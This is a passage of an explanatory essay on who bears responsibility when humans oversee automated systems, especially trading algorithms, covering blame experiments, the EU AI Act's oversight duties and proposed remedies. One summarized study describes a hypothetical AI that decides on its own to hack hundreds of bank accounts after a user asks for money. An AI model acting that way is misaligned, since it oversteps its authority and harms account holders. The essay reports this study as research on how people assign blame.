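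At Citigroup, for example, a London manager who expected to answer personally for an erroneous basket would have had a strong reason to ask why New York had a hard block and London did not. The manager probably could not have installed the block alone, but could have demanded it from the people who ran the system. Over nine years, one of the managers could plausibly have succeeded.

This argument gets weaker further down the firm. A trader can complain about a bad alert window but cannot make the bank redesign it. The controllability principle is about right for traders and technicians, because they cannot use the pressure to get a better system.

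Even senior managers may respond to the pressure by collecting emails, minutes and signed reports to prove that they took reasonable steps, and some of that paperwork will make nobody safer. Regulators could discourage this by giving more weight to what the firm changed after a warning than to how thoroughly it documented its discussions.

Naming someone in advance can also prevent a responsibility gap. A senior manager who is responsible in writing for algorithmic trading cannot easily blame someone else, because the job includes making sure that the parts work together. Victims and the public can demand an explanation from that manager, even if the manager does not deserve punishment.

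Naming a person as responsible does not give them control. If a firm fills a responsibility gap by naming a trader who cannot read the code, change the limits or use the kill function, it creates a moral crumple zone. The rules would be fairer if they required firms to give every named person the power their role needs, and to name an owner for each hard block as well as an approver for each change. The owner of a limit has months to set it properly, and the trader would no longer be the only person named when an order that should have been blocked reaches the market.

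## Experiments on who is blamed and who feels responsible

A firm can name a trader to supervise an algorithm, but it can't decide how much others will blame that trader after a failure or how responsible the trader will feel. Blame and felt responsibility can differ. For example, a supervisor who pressed the only button available may feel that the computer made the decision, while others may see the supervisor as having approved it.

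Psychologists usually study blame by asking people to read about an accident and rate how much they blame the humans and machines involved. To study felt responsibility, they have participants act as the supervisor and ask how responsible they feel. None of the experiments described here used traders. They involve cars, aircraft, drones and an AI that robs a bank, so they are better evidence about blame in general than about blame on a trading desk.

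### Two drivers in one car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) gave participants in the United States descriptions of crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car of interest had a main driver and a second driver, who monitored the first and could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame on a scale up to 100 and, in the first three studies, also rated how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined blame for the car and blame for its manufacturer into one measure of blame for the machine.

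In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. Participants mostly blamed whoever made the mistake. Being at fault added 64 points to a driver's rating in the first study and 58 in the second, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made little difference.

In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. Both had now made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more:

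| Study | Participants | Extra blame on the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short description | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short description, some other car types | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between one death and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last row deserves the most weight because it comes from the largest and most representative sample. The 2.6-point gap is statistically reliable with 2,000 participants, and 33 of the 40 demographic groups leaned the same way. But the gap is so small that a driver facing public anger would hardly notice it. Anyone citing these experiments as proof that people unfairly blame the human should also give that figure.

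Another result from the first study fits Elish's idea better. Having a human in the car slightly reduced the blame placed on the machine. When a machine was the main driver, participants gave it 68 points of blame if another machine monitored it and 57 if a human did, although the main driver had done exactly the same thing in both cases.

However, these stories don't fully test the moral crumple zone, because the short descriptions don't indicate that the human had less chance than the machine to prevent the crash. If both had the same chance and both failed, blaming the human somewhat more may be a bias, but the human still deserves some blame.

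### Blame for people who could do little

An experiment on partly automated driving comes closer to a proper test. According to TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics*, participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes even though they recognized that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid them. The researchers call this mismatch a "culpability gap". Participants apparently did not need to be told that supervising a machine is difficult. Some of the blame may still have been fair, because the driver's ability to avoid the crashes was reduced but not eliminated.

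One possible reason is that people consider duties as well as abilities. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving generative AI, uses a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. In that model, blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether someone was obliged to prevent it and was able to. The ability condition is close to the control test. The obligation condition could explain why people still blame a driver who can do little, since they know drivers are supposed to watch the road.

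If a financial rule requires a trader to monitor an algorithm, observers may blame the trader for its failure because of that obligation, even if the firm never provided a usable kill function.

People can also shift their attention to an earlier decision. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, examined responsibility for crashes of fully driverless cars, whose occupants do not drive. They found that people held occupants responsible because they expected them to foresee what might happen if they used such a car, not because they believed the occupants had more control over the driving. By the same reasoning, a trader could prove that nobody had time to stop an algorithm and still be blamed for choosing it. Sometimes that would be fair, since whoever picked an algorithm with no price limit before the 2010 Flash Crash had a safer method available. But a trader whose desk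 offers only one algorithm has made no real choice.

Observers may also assume that stopping a machine is easy. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants commented on scenarios in which an AI behaved badly toward a person. Many asked why the person hadn't simply shut it down and used another one. Some blamed the programmer, and the more experienced users often pointed to unclear instructions from the person. The question about shutting it down is reasonable for a chatbot, because switching one off has almost no consequences. Disconnecting Knight Capital's system was a harder decision, but someone reading about the loss the next day might well ask the same question.

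### When observers blame the machine more

Other experiments found the opposite of what the moral crumple zone would predict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* contrasts Awad's results with a 2021 study by Franklin and colleagues, whose participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. In an initial study for *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, people blamed autonomous vehicles more than human-driven ones in five of six accident scenarios.

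Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, suggest how to reconcile these findings. They report that in earlier work, people tend to blame a machine more than a human for the same mistake when each drives alone, but often blame the human more when the two share control. Their own experiment tested whether how work is divided between human and machine matters in air traffic control as well as driving.

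One experiment assigned each of 988 people, representative of the British population by age, gender and race, to one of three arrangements. The AI was either a tool that analysed information for a human who made the decisions, a trainee that acted under human supervision, or a manager in full control with no human intervention. After a failure, participants rated how much they blamed the human and the AI from 1 to 10.

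Across the three arrangements, participants blamed the AI more than the human, by 0.54 points in air traffic control and 0.70 in driving. These gaps equal about 6 and 8 points on a 100-point scale, larger than the opposite gap in Awad's national sample. The only exception was when the AI was a trainee. Participants then put more blame on the human supervisor, who had failed to step in when the trainee made a misjudgement.

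Unsurprisingly, participants blamed an AI manager more than a human who had no part in the decision. The result for the AI tool is more useful because the human made the final decision but relied on the AI's miscalculation, much as the Citigroup trader relied on a false figure on the screen. Participants still blamed the AI more, so they seem to have made some allowance for a person whose information was wrong.

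The exception is the arrangement most like a trading desk, in which the human watched the software act by itself and could step in. So the experiment supports Elish in this case, though it doesn't show that the extra blame was unfair. Participants knew that the supervisor had failed to intervene but apparently not how hard intervening would have been, and the word "trainee" implies that somebody else should answer for the mistakes.

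Trust also changed differently from blame. In air traffic control, trust in humans fell slightly more after a failure than trust in AI did, but people still trusted humans after a failure more than they had trusted AI before one. A company that blames its operator to protect trust in its software may therefore overestimate how much people trusted the software in the first place. The project that funded most of this research involved NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, which employed one of the researchers.

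### Who chose the method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied an AI that deliberately does something illegal, rather than one that makes a mistake, as in these driving and air traffic stories. British and American participants read about a user whose request led an AI to hack hundreds of bank accounts. The researchers varied how much the user had decided for himself. In a later study, the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Each study had about 160 participants, who rated blame from 0 to 100.

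| What happened | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI told the human to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

In the first three rows, participants blamed whoever had chosen the method, even when the AI carried out the hack and Brown was further from the harm. This matches how the American courts treated Michael Coscia, who had specified the deceptive orders that his software placed. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people blame the nearest human regardless of what that person decided.

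Participants still blamed a person who chose to hack more than an AI that made the same choice (94 points versus 74). In the fourth row, the human was only following the AI's instruction, but participants blamed the human much more than the AI. That seems reasonable, since a person can refuse an instruction to rob a bank.

Brown received about 50 points, half the scale, even in the second row, where he only asked for money and could hardly have expected a burglary. If that is the baseline for a user who made a vague but innocent request, a trader who gives an algorithm a normal instruction can expect some blame too.

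Two further changes reduced the blame on Brown. In one study, the story added a developer that had skipped security tests before releasing the AI. Brown's blame ratings fell, although this version also said he had left the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings stayed about the same. In another study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's blame dropped from 50 to 28 when the AI had chosen to hack, even though his conduct was the same.

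A first news report on a trading incident may mention only a trader and a computer, while a regulator's report may also describe the order screen, the limits, the monitoring teams and the people who ignored an audit. If readers respond as these participants did, they should blame the trader less after reading the longer account, simply because it involves others. The trader would deserve some of that reduction, but splitting one program into two parts told participants nothing new about Brown, so a firm could also use a complicated account to hide a real culprit.

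Carro and Lagnado argue that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants kept blaming humans even when the AI had chosen the crime. But a survey can only show whom people blame, not whether anyone deserves it, so the results better support the claim that the public will probably fill such a gap by blaming humans.

The bank story also differs from most trading failures, because an ordinary execution algorithm told to sell shares does not decide to break the law. The results are therefore more relevant to software that devises its own strategies, such as Tyler Capital's, than to an execution algorithm such as Citigroup's.

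### How responsible supervisors feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants, recruited online, supervise a simulated delivery drone instead of asking them to judge someone else. Each participant watched ten videos of flights. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound warned of a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

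A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or only one action to choose from. The AI always left the correct action available, except in the last flight, where the researchers made every action lead to a crash so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated their own moral responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on a seven-point scale.

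People with only one available action felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six. The test statistics imply that the number of actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in how participants ranked their own responsibility, a large effect for an experiment like this. Having one alternative was enough to make people feel responsible, and there was no significant difference between having two, four and six actions.

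The single-action group also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Everyone had seen the same kind of video and the same sensor readings, so this group probably felt less knowledgeable because they had no choice, not because they had less information.

Participants' sense of responsibility was a poor indicator of how much control they had. Even those with six actions could not have prevented the last crash, so under the control test they did not deserve blame for it. Yet they felt more responsible than participants with one action. Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that a better choice would have avoided. Even so, a supervisor with several actions available could sincerely accept blame for a failure that none of those actions would have prevented. Employers and investigators should therefore be cautious about treating a supervisor's admission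 of fault as evidence of fault.

Participants in the single-action group felt less responsible, but they did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, the same was true of the AI, but the results show a small difference between the groups with one action and six, accounting for only about 4% of the variation.

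One likely reason these ratings barely moved is that participants rated each party separately, so they could lower their own rating without raising another. The developer had also done the same thing in every group, so participants had little reason to judge it differently. The experiment was not designed to test these explanations. Faas and colleagues note that people rated the AI and its developer as about equally responsible, and they infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, which most philosophers would reject. The ratings may not show this, because people also use "responsible" to mean only that something caused an outcome, as when they say the weather was responsible for a delay.

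If supervisors lose their sense of responsibility and nobody else gains it, people feel a responsibility gap. This could turn into a moral crumple zone once outsiders get involved, because they may see only that a person approved the action, while that person considered the approval a formality. Faas and colleagues recommend telling supervisors clearly where their responsibility ends, partly so that they do not become scapegoats. Supervisors would then be less surprised to be blamed, but the warning would not make the blame fair.

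Participants were technically free to reject the single action, but they rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions across the groups. Faas and colleagues think this was because doing nothing could not save the drone. A trader often has a better alternative because cancelling an order usually limits the damage, so the Citigroup trader had a real option to cancel everything.

The single-action group also made better decisions and made them faster. Removing only some of the bad options did not significantly improve accuracy. This weakens the case for relying on a human supervisor to add safety, because performance improved only when the human had nothing left to decide. A trading firm that trusts an automatic check enough to leave the trader one permitted action should make the check a hard block and take responsibility for it, since asking the trader to click "OK" puts their name on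 the record without using their judgement.

### From drones and cars to trading desks

Awad and Levine conjectured that their results might extend to fields where people already work with machines, such as financial analysis. There are several reasons to be careful about that conjecture.

A pedestrian's death produces more anger than a bank's loss of $48 million, and the loss may have few sympathetic victims, but it is hard to say how much this difference matters. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 Americans about the use of a fertilizer that could pollute groundwater. People's judgments of how wrong the action was depended far more on whether the user knew about the danger than on whether anyone fell ill. If that holds in finance, what a trader knew may matter more to observers than how much money was lost. But these were judgments of wrongness, and people may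 be more sensitive to losses when they assign blame or punishment.

The people who formally judge a trader also differ from the participants. Regulators have months to read system logs and know that a bank should have a hard block. They probably won't take the trader's role for granted as a newspaper reader might, although hindsight can affect experts too. *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024) examined how an external party such as an auditor assigns responsibility for automation failures, but its participants were university students.

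*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) did survey professionals, in this case fire service personnel. Ambulance crews might have to treat a patient while supervising the driving, much like the Citigroup monitoring team, which was also answering clients' calls. According to the paper, few studies have asked people in this job how they assign responsibility for crashes. Experienced supervisors might be more forgiving because they know how alerts pile up, or harsher because they believe they would have noticed the problem.

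High pay could make observers less sympathetic to a trader, because they might see a large salary as partly payment for staying alert and accepting the consequences. It could also change how responsible traders feel, since someone with a bonus at stake has a strong reason to insist that the software made the decision. None of these experiments varied pay, and the drone supervisors lost nothing when a drone crashed.

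The most important difference is that most of the experiments leave out the employer, even though a bank can absorb a fine that would ruin a trader. Mei's participants rated only a human and an AI, Awad combined the car with its manufacturer, and Faas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the supervisor's organization. Stuart and Kneer included a company, and found no overall difference in how wrong people considered the same act by an employee, a company or a robot. But each participant judged only one of the three, so the experiment can't show how people divide blame between a company and its employee.

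Moral blame also differs from the duty to pay, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* points out. A single blame rating would miss a case in which the public thinks the trader was careless but the bank should pay.

A better experiment for trading would describe the same loss to every participant but vary whether the trader had two seconds or ten minutes to stop the algorithm, and whether the bank had already paid a fine. Participants would then say separately how much they blamed the trader, whether the bank should dismiss the trader, and who should bear the cost. If people blamed the trader almost as much with two seconds as with ten minutes, that would strongly support Elish's argument. If the bank's fine made them less willing to see the trader dismissed, that would suggest that penalties on firms protect employees from dismissal as well as from the financial cost. Running the same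 experiment with traders, compliance officers and regulators would show whether the people who make these decisions respond as the public does.

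## Human oversight in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Financial rules mostly regulate the firm that uses a trading algorithm, but the AI Act also requires the company that makes a high-risk system to build it so that a person can understand, override and stop it.

If the duties work as intended, an overseer should have enough control to avoid becoming a moral crumple zone. Critics think the duties can have the opposite effect, because a company can defend a bad system by pointing to the person overseeing it. The duties almost certainly don't cover trading algorithms, but the argument over their effect applies to a supervising trader as much as to a doctor or a benefits official.

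### What the overseer must receive

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys software that reads brain scans, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, sets out the human oversight that the provider must make possible. Its *Article 26* covers the deployer's duties.

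| What the overseer should have | Who must supply it | Condition of the control test |
|---|---|---|
| An understanding of the system's abilities and limits, and a way to monitor it | Provider | Information |
| Awareness of the tendency to over-trust a machine | Provider | Information |
| A way to interpret the output correctly | Provider | Information |
| The ability to ignore, override or reverse the output | Provider | Authority |
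| A "stop" button or similar means of halting the system in a safe state | Provider | Authority, and time if it works quickly |
| Competence and training | Deployer | Information |
| Authority | Deployer | Authority |
| Support | Deployer | Possibly time |

Each of the two articles is of little use without the other, because the person overseeing a system needs both a stop button and the authority to press it without asking a manager.

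The rules are weakest on time, because neither article sets a minimum period for an overseer to react. A court could read a duty to allow enough time into the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively", and the deployer's duty of support might include hiring enough staff. But a provider could supply a clear display and a working stop button for a system that causes harm before anyone can press the button.

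Stopping a trading system is also not always enough to achieve a "safe state". Knight Capital would still have held its unwanted positions after disconnecting its software, so an overseer of such a system needs to know what to do after stopping it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer cannot act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have confirmed it separately. This resembles the second check that Knight did not require, and it prevents any single employee from being the last safeguard. However, EU or national law can waive the requirement in policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to someone being detained.

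Deployers must also monitor a high-risk system in use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law. They still have a separate duty to choose competent overseers and give them authority.

### Why trading algorithms fall outside

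These rules could apply to a trading algorithm only if it is an AI system under the Act. A program that only follows rules written by people, as Citigroup's execution algorithm apparently did, probably does not meet the definition. Software that learns its own strategies, like Tyler Capital's, is much more likely to meet it.

AI-based algorithmic trading is not normally a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, according to *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. But a trading system meant to interact directly with people, such as an app that discusses orders with small investors, may have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

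The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help explain why. Apart from AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the Act has a closed list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services. The entry on critical infrastructure covers digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. It applies only to AI that protects against physical harm, so a control that prevents a market crash would not qualify.

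The list does include AI that assesses whether a person is creditworthy. But the draft excludes systems used only to decide whether an investor may borrow against existing securities, because that kind of credit does not count as an essential service under it.

These exclusions fit the Act's stated purpose for human oversight, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But they also mean that an AI system a bank uses to evaluate its traders could be high-risk, because the list covers the management of workers, even though the trading system those traders supervise is not.

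The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It delayed the duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service has since updated, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

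The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a high-risk system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Someone overseeing an old system could therefore wait years for a usable stop button, although old systems may need one most.

### The objection that oversight protects the system

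Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known case against oversight duties. It surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overriding only those. Second, the policies legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, blame can shift from the agency and the software company to that person.

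A bank that relies on soft blocks can likewise tell its auditors that a human reviews every unusual order, but that offers little reassurance when the reviewer may face 711 alerts in a single window.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. The agency would therefore bear the burden of proof. Green's evidence that people are poor overseers is stronger than his evidence that oversight policies make matters worse. To establish the second claim, he would have to show that agencies adopt bad algorithms they would have rejected without a promise of human review, which is plausible but hard to observe.

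In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) share part of Green's concern, but they want to improve human oversight rather than replace it. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach a similar view from studying industrial disasters. They argue that many technical approaches to AI safety end up passing responsibility to front-line developers or users. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that a new flight-control subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not learn about. Fatal accidents followed. Telling those pilots to stay alert would hardly have helped, because they lacked information that only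 the manufacturer could provide.

The Act's treatment of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine, has a related weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. The bias depends on the system's design, which the provider controls, and on working conditions, such as how many cases an overseer has to review in an hour, most of which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators could easily enforce a duty about what someone is aware of.

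An awareness duty could even make unfair blame more likely, as could the compulsory qualifications that Culley proposes, because a firm could cite the training against an employee who trusted the machine. If the Citigroup trader had been told that people tend to click through warnings, the most important warning would still have been at the bottom of the list.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the technical standards under the EU AI Act should draw on research into how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for automation bias. There is still time for this, because by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

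### Replies to the objection

A defender of the Act can reply that Articles 14 and 26 place oversight duties on companies, not on the overseer. The EU trading rules, by contrast, require monitoring staff to respond in time. If an overseer lacks the authority to stop a high-risk system, that is evidence that the deployer broke the law. The overseer then has a better defense against public blame, but may still be fired.

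Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the output, because the category depends on what the system is for. For example, a company that wants to use AI to decide who receives public benefits has to meet the Act's requirements no matter how many officials check the system's recommendations.

Some exceptions rely on the kind of human review that Green distrusts. In the draft's example, an AI system summarizes medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The system is not classed as high-risk because it performs a narrow task and the official must review the relevant information in the reports. But an official with a long queue may read only the summary and make the wrong decision if it omits a diagnosis. The Act would not have required the provider to help the official notice the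 omission.

The other reply is that people do catch errors. The Citigroup trader found the mistaken order before either monitoring team did, and the head of trading at Tyler Capital shut down software that nobody could watch properly. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can help. A person may take over when the system reaches its limits, detect and correct a bad output, or work with the system so that the two do better together than either would alone. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone does not count. They also acknowledge that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

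These replies weaken the claim that oversight duties are useless. But they do not help an overseer whose employer complies only on paper, so how the duties are enforced matters a great deal. Some remedies could make the duties fairer: matching accountability to control, testing overseers' response times, recording what they saw, and making the organization liable first.

### Matching accountability to control

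Porter and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "responsible": causing an outcome, having a role that includes preventing it, being legally liable for it, and being morally responsible for it. A supervising trader clearly has such a role, but this does not prove that the trader is morally responsible whenever the algorithm fails.

They also propose that a fair role should be clearly described, suit the circumstances, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. The role of Citigroup's cover team did not meet the last criterion because the team also had clients to answer.

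A firm can match overseers' accountability to their control by giving them more power or by holding them accountable for less. More power would meet the control test's authority condition but would not give overseers more information or time, so it would not have helped the Citigroup trader notice the mistake sooner. Holding overseers accountable for less is fairer to them, but someone else must then answer for the rest, or there will be a responsibility gap.

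Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, would assign much of the oversight to whoever sets the rules before the system starts. They discuss AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves. Their example is an agent that manages correspondence for a woman who leads a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every message, she might as well not have the agent. If she only looked at patterns afterwards, she could miss a reply that revealed a student's unpublished work.

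Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent control it mainly beforehand, through a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her. She might, for instance, tell it to pass on every message from a journalist. The agent works within the agenda, and afterwards she inspects its records and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and intend it to supplement intervention while the agent is running.

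Trading firms already do something like this with pre-trade controls. But Baum and colleagues also want a system to follow the broader reasons behind an instruction. In the theory they use, a system "tracks" a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Their example of a system that fails to do this is a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

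In 2010, Waddell & Reed's trading algorithm followed its instruction to sell 9% of recent volume without regard to price. The company presumably wanted a reasonable price, and a price limit would have made the algorithm take that into account too.

Baum and colleagues hold that if an agent causes harm, the person who set its agenda is answerable even if that person was not at fault. Being answerable means owing the people affected an explanation, because the person had an earlier chance to take precautions. It does not automatically mean deserving punishment. This would apply to the managers who decided which hard blocks Citigroup's London desk should have, and who have never had to explain themselves publicly.

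Anticipatory oversight best meets the time condition, because someone who sets limits in advance has days or weeks to think about them. It also meets the authority condition if that person has the power to change the limits. Lack of information remains a problem. No one at Knight would have written a rule about Power Peg, since hardly anyone remembered that it existed. A general limit on the firm's total orders would have worked even if nobody had foreseen the cause, but not every danger can be controlled with such a simple limit.

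Employers and newspapers may also ignore the difference between answering for a system and being at fault. The proposal would then only move the moral crumple zone from the person watching the agent to the person who configured it, who could easily be a junior employee who typed in a manager's instructions. In that case, the manager should count as the one who set the agenda.

### Testing whether anyone can stop it in time

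A deployer can measure whether an overseer has enough time. If harm builds up at a steady rate, the total before the system stops is:

harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to understand + time to stop)

Citigroup's algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in nearly 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute on average. At that pace, someone would have had to stop it within about 35 seconds to keep the sale to the intended $58 million. The monitoring team's alerts appeared within six seconds, which left less than half a minute to notice them, work out what they meant and cancel the order. The trader took more than three minutes to cancel it after seeing the strange position on the risk screen. The real pace of selling was probably uneven, but a drill would still have shown the firm that its staff could not prevent a large loss.

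Such drills could draw on the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for detecting errors. The error has to be detectable, the overseer has to be able to detect it, and the available intervention has to work. A firm could insert faulty orders into a copy of its system without telling the staff on duty, and record how long each step took. If staff did not notice the faulty orders, the display might need changing. If they noticed immediately but could not cancel the orders, the problem would be in the kill function.

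Testing directly addresses the time condition and can also reveal missing information. Article 14 does not require such a test, but a regulator could reasonably ask for one as evidence that oversight is effective.

A drill is useful only if the firm acts on the result. If nobody can respond quickly enough, more training is unlikely to help, and the firm should add an automatic block, slow the system down or not use it. A drill also tends to be easier than a real failure, because staff may guess that it is a test and the next failure may not resemble any the firm has rehearsed. The firm should not treat a pass as proof that the overseer could have stopped every later failure.

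### Recording what was on the screen

After a failure, it can be easier to find out what the software did than what the overseer could see, such as the first 18 alerts in the Citigroup trader's window.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial law requires. But a log of the system's actions may omit the screen layout, the order of the warnings and any delay in displaying them. The six-month minimum is also shorter than the two years between the Citigroup crash and the regulators' findings.

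A better rule would require the deployer to record what it showed the overseer and when, along with each attempt to intervene, and to keep these records until any investigation or dispute is over. The overseer should also have a right to a copy, because otherwise their employer controls the best evidence about whether they deserved to lose their job.

These records would help others judge whether the overseer met the information condition, but would not give the overseer any more information during the failure. They might improve the information overseers have over time if the firm used them to find warnings that people habitually dismiss. The records cannot prove what someone understood. An employer might present a picture of the warning as conclusive, although it was one of hundreds that day. Investigators would also need the earlier alerts to know how often the same warning had been a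 false alarm. Continuous recording is also intrusive, so firms should not use it for unrelated monitoring, such as timing lunch breaks.

### Making the organization liable first

Under organization-first liability, an injured person or a regulator would bring any claim against the firm. The firm could recover money from the overseer only for deliberate or reckless conduct. Financial regulators took a similar approach with Citigroup, Knight and Goldman Sachs, where they fined the firms but not the staff.

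This remedy does not by itself meet any condition of the control test, because an overseer who lacked information, time or authority would still lack them after the law changed. But it puts the cost on the organization that can provide all three, which gives that organization a financial reason to do so. It also helps injured people, who would not have to work out which employee was at fault before claiming.

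The incentive is weaker if the firm can treat fines as an ordinary cost. Two organizations may also be involved, as when a hospital pays for an error caused by a software company's badly designed display. The hospital should be able to recover the money from the company. Otherwise it replaces the doctor as the liability sink.

Liability also does not control how an employer treats its staff. A regulator could require firms to report whom they had disciplined and why, then compare those reports with the saved records and the results of any drills.

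### Which lessons apply outside trading

Speed is the most obvious difference between trading and most other uses of AI. An algorithm can send thousands of orders before a person finishes reading a warning, whereas a radiologist usually has minutes to examine a scan. But a radiologist with a hundred scans to review may have no more time for each one than a trader has for an alert, so firms should measure the time available in slower work too.

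Hard blocks are more difficult to copy. They work in trading because a mistake often shows up as a number, such as an order worth billions of dollars or a total larger than the client requested. But many harmful AI outputs look normal. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States tend to have lower healthcare costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the error, and no limit on individual scores would have caught it.

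That kind of error calls for people who look at many decisions together. Gaube and colleagues recommend separate layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs as they appear and others review the system over time or enforce the rules. Citigroup's internal auditors were reviewing the system over time in 2020, but the bank left the alert window unchanged. Other organizations can also separate these layers, provided the reviewers have the power to change the system.

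Trading losses are also unusually easy to repair, because exchanges can cancel trades and banks can compensate customers. These remedies have limits, as the small investors who bought during Everbright's surge learned. But no payment fully repairs a missed brain haemorrhage or the deportation of someone who had a right to asylum. In such cases, making the organization liable first is still fairer than making the overseer pay, but it is a much less adequate remedy for the victim than it is in trading. Proving before deployment that the overseer can catch errors is therefore more important in medical and asylum decisions.

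A trading firm can also end most failures by cancelling its orders and then deciding what to do with its positions. But a hospital that switches off its scan-reading software still has patients waiting, so the overseer can stop the system safely only if the hospital has kept enough radiologists to read the scans without it.
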